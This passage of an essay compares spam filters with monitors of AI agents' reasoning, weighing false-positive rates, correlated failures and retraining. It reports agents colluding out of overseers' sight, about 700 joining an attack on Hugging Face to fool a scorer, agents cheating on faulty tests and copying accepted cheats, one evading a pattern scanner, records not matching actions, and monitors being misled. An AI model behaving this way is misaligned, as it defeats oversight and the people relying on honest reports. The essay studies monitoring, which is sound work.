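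Bad runs are rare, which has the small advantage of making false positive rates harder to disguise. The MSDN post criticizes companies that promised at most one false positive per 25,000 messages. If ten in every eleven messages are spam, only about 2,270 of those 25,000 are legitimate, so the promise allows a false positive rate of 0.04%, eleven times the apparent rate. When nearly every run is harmless, dividing false positives by all runs gives almost the same rate as dividing by harmless runs alone.

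A developer can measure recall without waiting for real harm by mixing known bad runs into the traffic. With 20 planted runs, the example monitor would catch about 19, and a monitor with half its recall would catch nine or ten. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested a training monitor on known reward hacks (ways of earning reward by cheating) and it reliably caught about 90% of them. Such tests can only include kinds of misbehaviour that someone already knows about.

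### What one miss costs

An agent's action may be impossible to undo if a monitor misses it, whereas a missed spam message takes seconds to delete and causes "slight irritation", in Fawcett's words. The immediate consequences for Hugging Face were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have had much worse consequences.

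A filter that catches 95% of spam on average is useful, but the same rate may not be good enough for a reasoning monitor. If ten harmful runs each have an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does.

The best threshold also depends on how bad a miss is. Androutsopoulos and colleagues' rule for email sets the threshold at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where a false positive is $\lambda$ times as bad as a miss. If missing a harmful run is 1,000 times as bad as reviewing an innocent one, $\lambda$ is 0.001, and the monitor should flag any run with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. By that standard, reviewing 106 runs to find one harmful one is easily worthwhile.

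A monitor may also get several chances to catch a harmful run, whereas a filter usually judges a message once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a run as it develops and can pause it for the user to review. The Hugging Face attack took days, and OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Extra chances don't help when a single command does the damage.

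### Many spammers and a few models

Spammers worked largely independently, whereas the agents that a monitor watches are mostly copies of a few models. Suppose each adversary has a 5% chance of evading detection. Of 1,000 independent spammers, about 50 will succeed. If 1,000 copies of a model all behave alike, there is a 95% chance that none succeeds and a 5% chance that they all do. The expected number of successes is 50 in both cases, but with copies the monitor can look perfect until it fails completely. But a developer who finds the weakness can fix every copy at once.

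Copies can also cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents in OpenAI's tests had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a spammer has little reason to do for a competitor. If agents can pool what they learn, a limit on how often each one can test a monitor will protect the monitor less than a per-account limit protects a spam filter.

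### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other even without planning to cooperate. Vaid told agents not to cheat on the problems with a faulty test, and only 7% of those working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of each member's code, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

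Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it most often when the record marked it as accepted, but a majority copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Part of that gap may have other causes, since seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that exposure to cheating matters.

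This makes the monitor's position worse. A cheat it has flagged can still influence any agent that reads the shared record, whereas other spammers never see a message that a filter has blocked. Removing the cheat from the record should help, though Vaid did not test this. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks down to 12%, but once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

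The spread also makes misbehaviour easier to find once a monitor has caught one case. If 44% of the agents around a known cheater are cheating, almost every flag among them will be correct, even at the false positive rate that overwhelmed the monitor with false alarms in the earlier example.

Cheating did not spread everywhere. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also don't show whether agents learn from each other how to hide cheating.

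### Adversaries without a standing aim

Unlike spammers, who want every message delivered, most models have no standing aim to get past a monitor, and this may be the monitor's greatest advantage. Even in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the tasks. METR found that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from the hardest 22%. If models mostly turn to deception when honest work can't succeed, developers can watch the hardest tasks more closely or remove the impossible ones.

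An aim that lasts only one task can still do damage. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, parts of the record did not match what the agent had done. Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor without giving it a lasting aim of doing so.

### Changing the sender

AI developers are in a much better position than email providers, who could block spammers but not retrain them. Developers can change the model, the tasks it learns from and what it can access.

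OpenAI did this with a model built to work for long periods, after staff noticed it getting around restrictions. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added the monitor that can pause a run, then restored limited access. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and everything they missed was minor. But the set of situations was small, and incidents like these had shaped the safeguards. Retrained spam filters also did well when researchers tested them on good words the filters had already learned.

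Developers can also decide where to use their safeguards. OpenAI had switched some of its safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Its technical report concludes that the safeguards it uses for released products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

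Developers have this control only over their own models, not over outside users or copies of a model that someone else has downloaded and retrained.

### Reading for sense

An early spam filter added up word weights, so an innocent word like "perl" could offset a suspicious one like "madam" whatever the message meant. A language model can detect that a paragraph of harmless text is unrelated to the plan to cheat that follows it. It can also read an agent's stated reasons, whereas spammers never included theirs in their messages. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent got past an automatic scanner that looked for a fixed pattern, but it had stated that aim openly in its reasoning, where a reader would easily have spotted it.

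The monitor has the advantage here as long as the reasoning is honest and complete. But because it understands text, an attacker can persuade it of something false. A spam filter based on word weights has many weaknesses, but it doesn't have this one. Charnock and colleagues report that METR could reliably mislead Anthropic's monitors with simple attacks, even after warning them.

### The case for dropping the comparison

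These differences could justify abandoning the comparison. The spam record covers independent sellers who always wanted their messages delivered, and filters that mostly counted words and whose users reported the spam that got through. Reasoning monitors differ on every one of these points, so neither the number of queries it took to beat a filter in 2005 nor the share of spam techniques that disappeared in four years predicts how quickly a monitor will fail.

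The comparison could also lead developers to the wrong remedy. Email providers kept updating their filters because they couldn't change the senders. An AI developer who copies them might keep repairing the monitor when it would be better to repair the model or take away its access to something dangerous. Researchers can also now test monitors directly. Nobody can check the comparison without such tests, and it seems unnecessary once researchers have run them.

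The objection is right about the numbers but weaker against the mechanism, which needs only a classifier whose output matters and text that is easy to change. It doesn't require word counts or a human seller. Lowd and Meek's word filters had almost nothing in common with Zhou and Tao's monitors, yet ordinary tests were a poor guide to how either would perform under attack.

Most direct experiments follow a single model through one training run, usually with simple cheats. None has followed a monitor through years of adaptation, a length of time that the spam archives do cover. The archives are most relevant to outside users, who can keep sending requests and watching for refusals, and least relevant to a model that gets no reward for passing its monitor.

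Spam is the wrong guide to harms that are rare and misses that nobody notices. Intrusion detection is closer, because network attacks are also rare and often go unnoticed. Its record is less encouraging than spam filtering's, because more than twenty years after Axelsson's warning, false alarm rates had barely improved.
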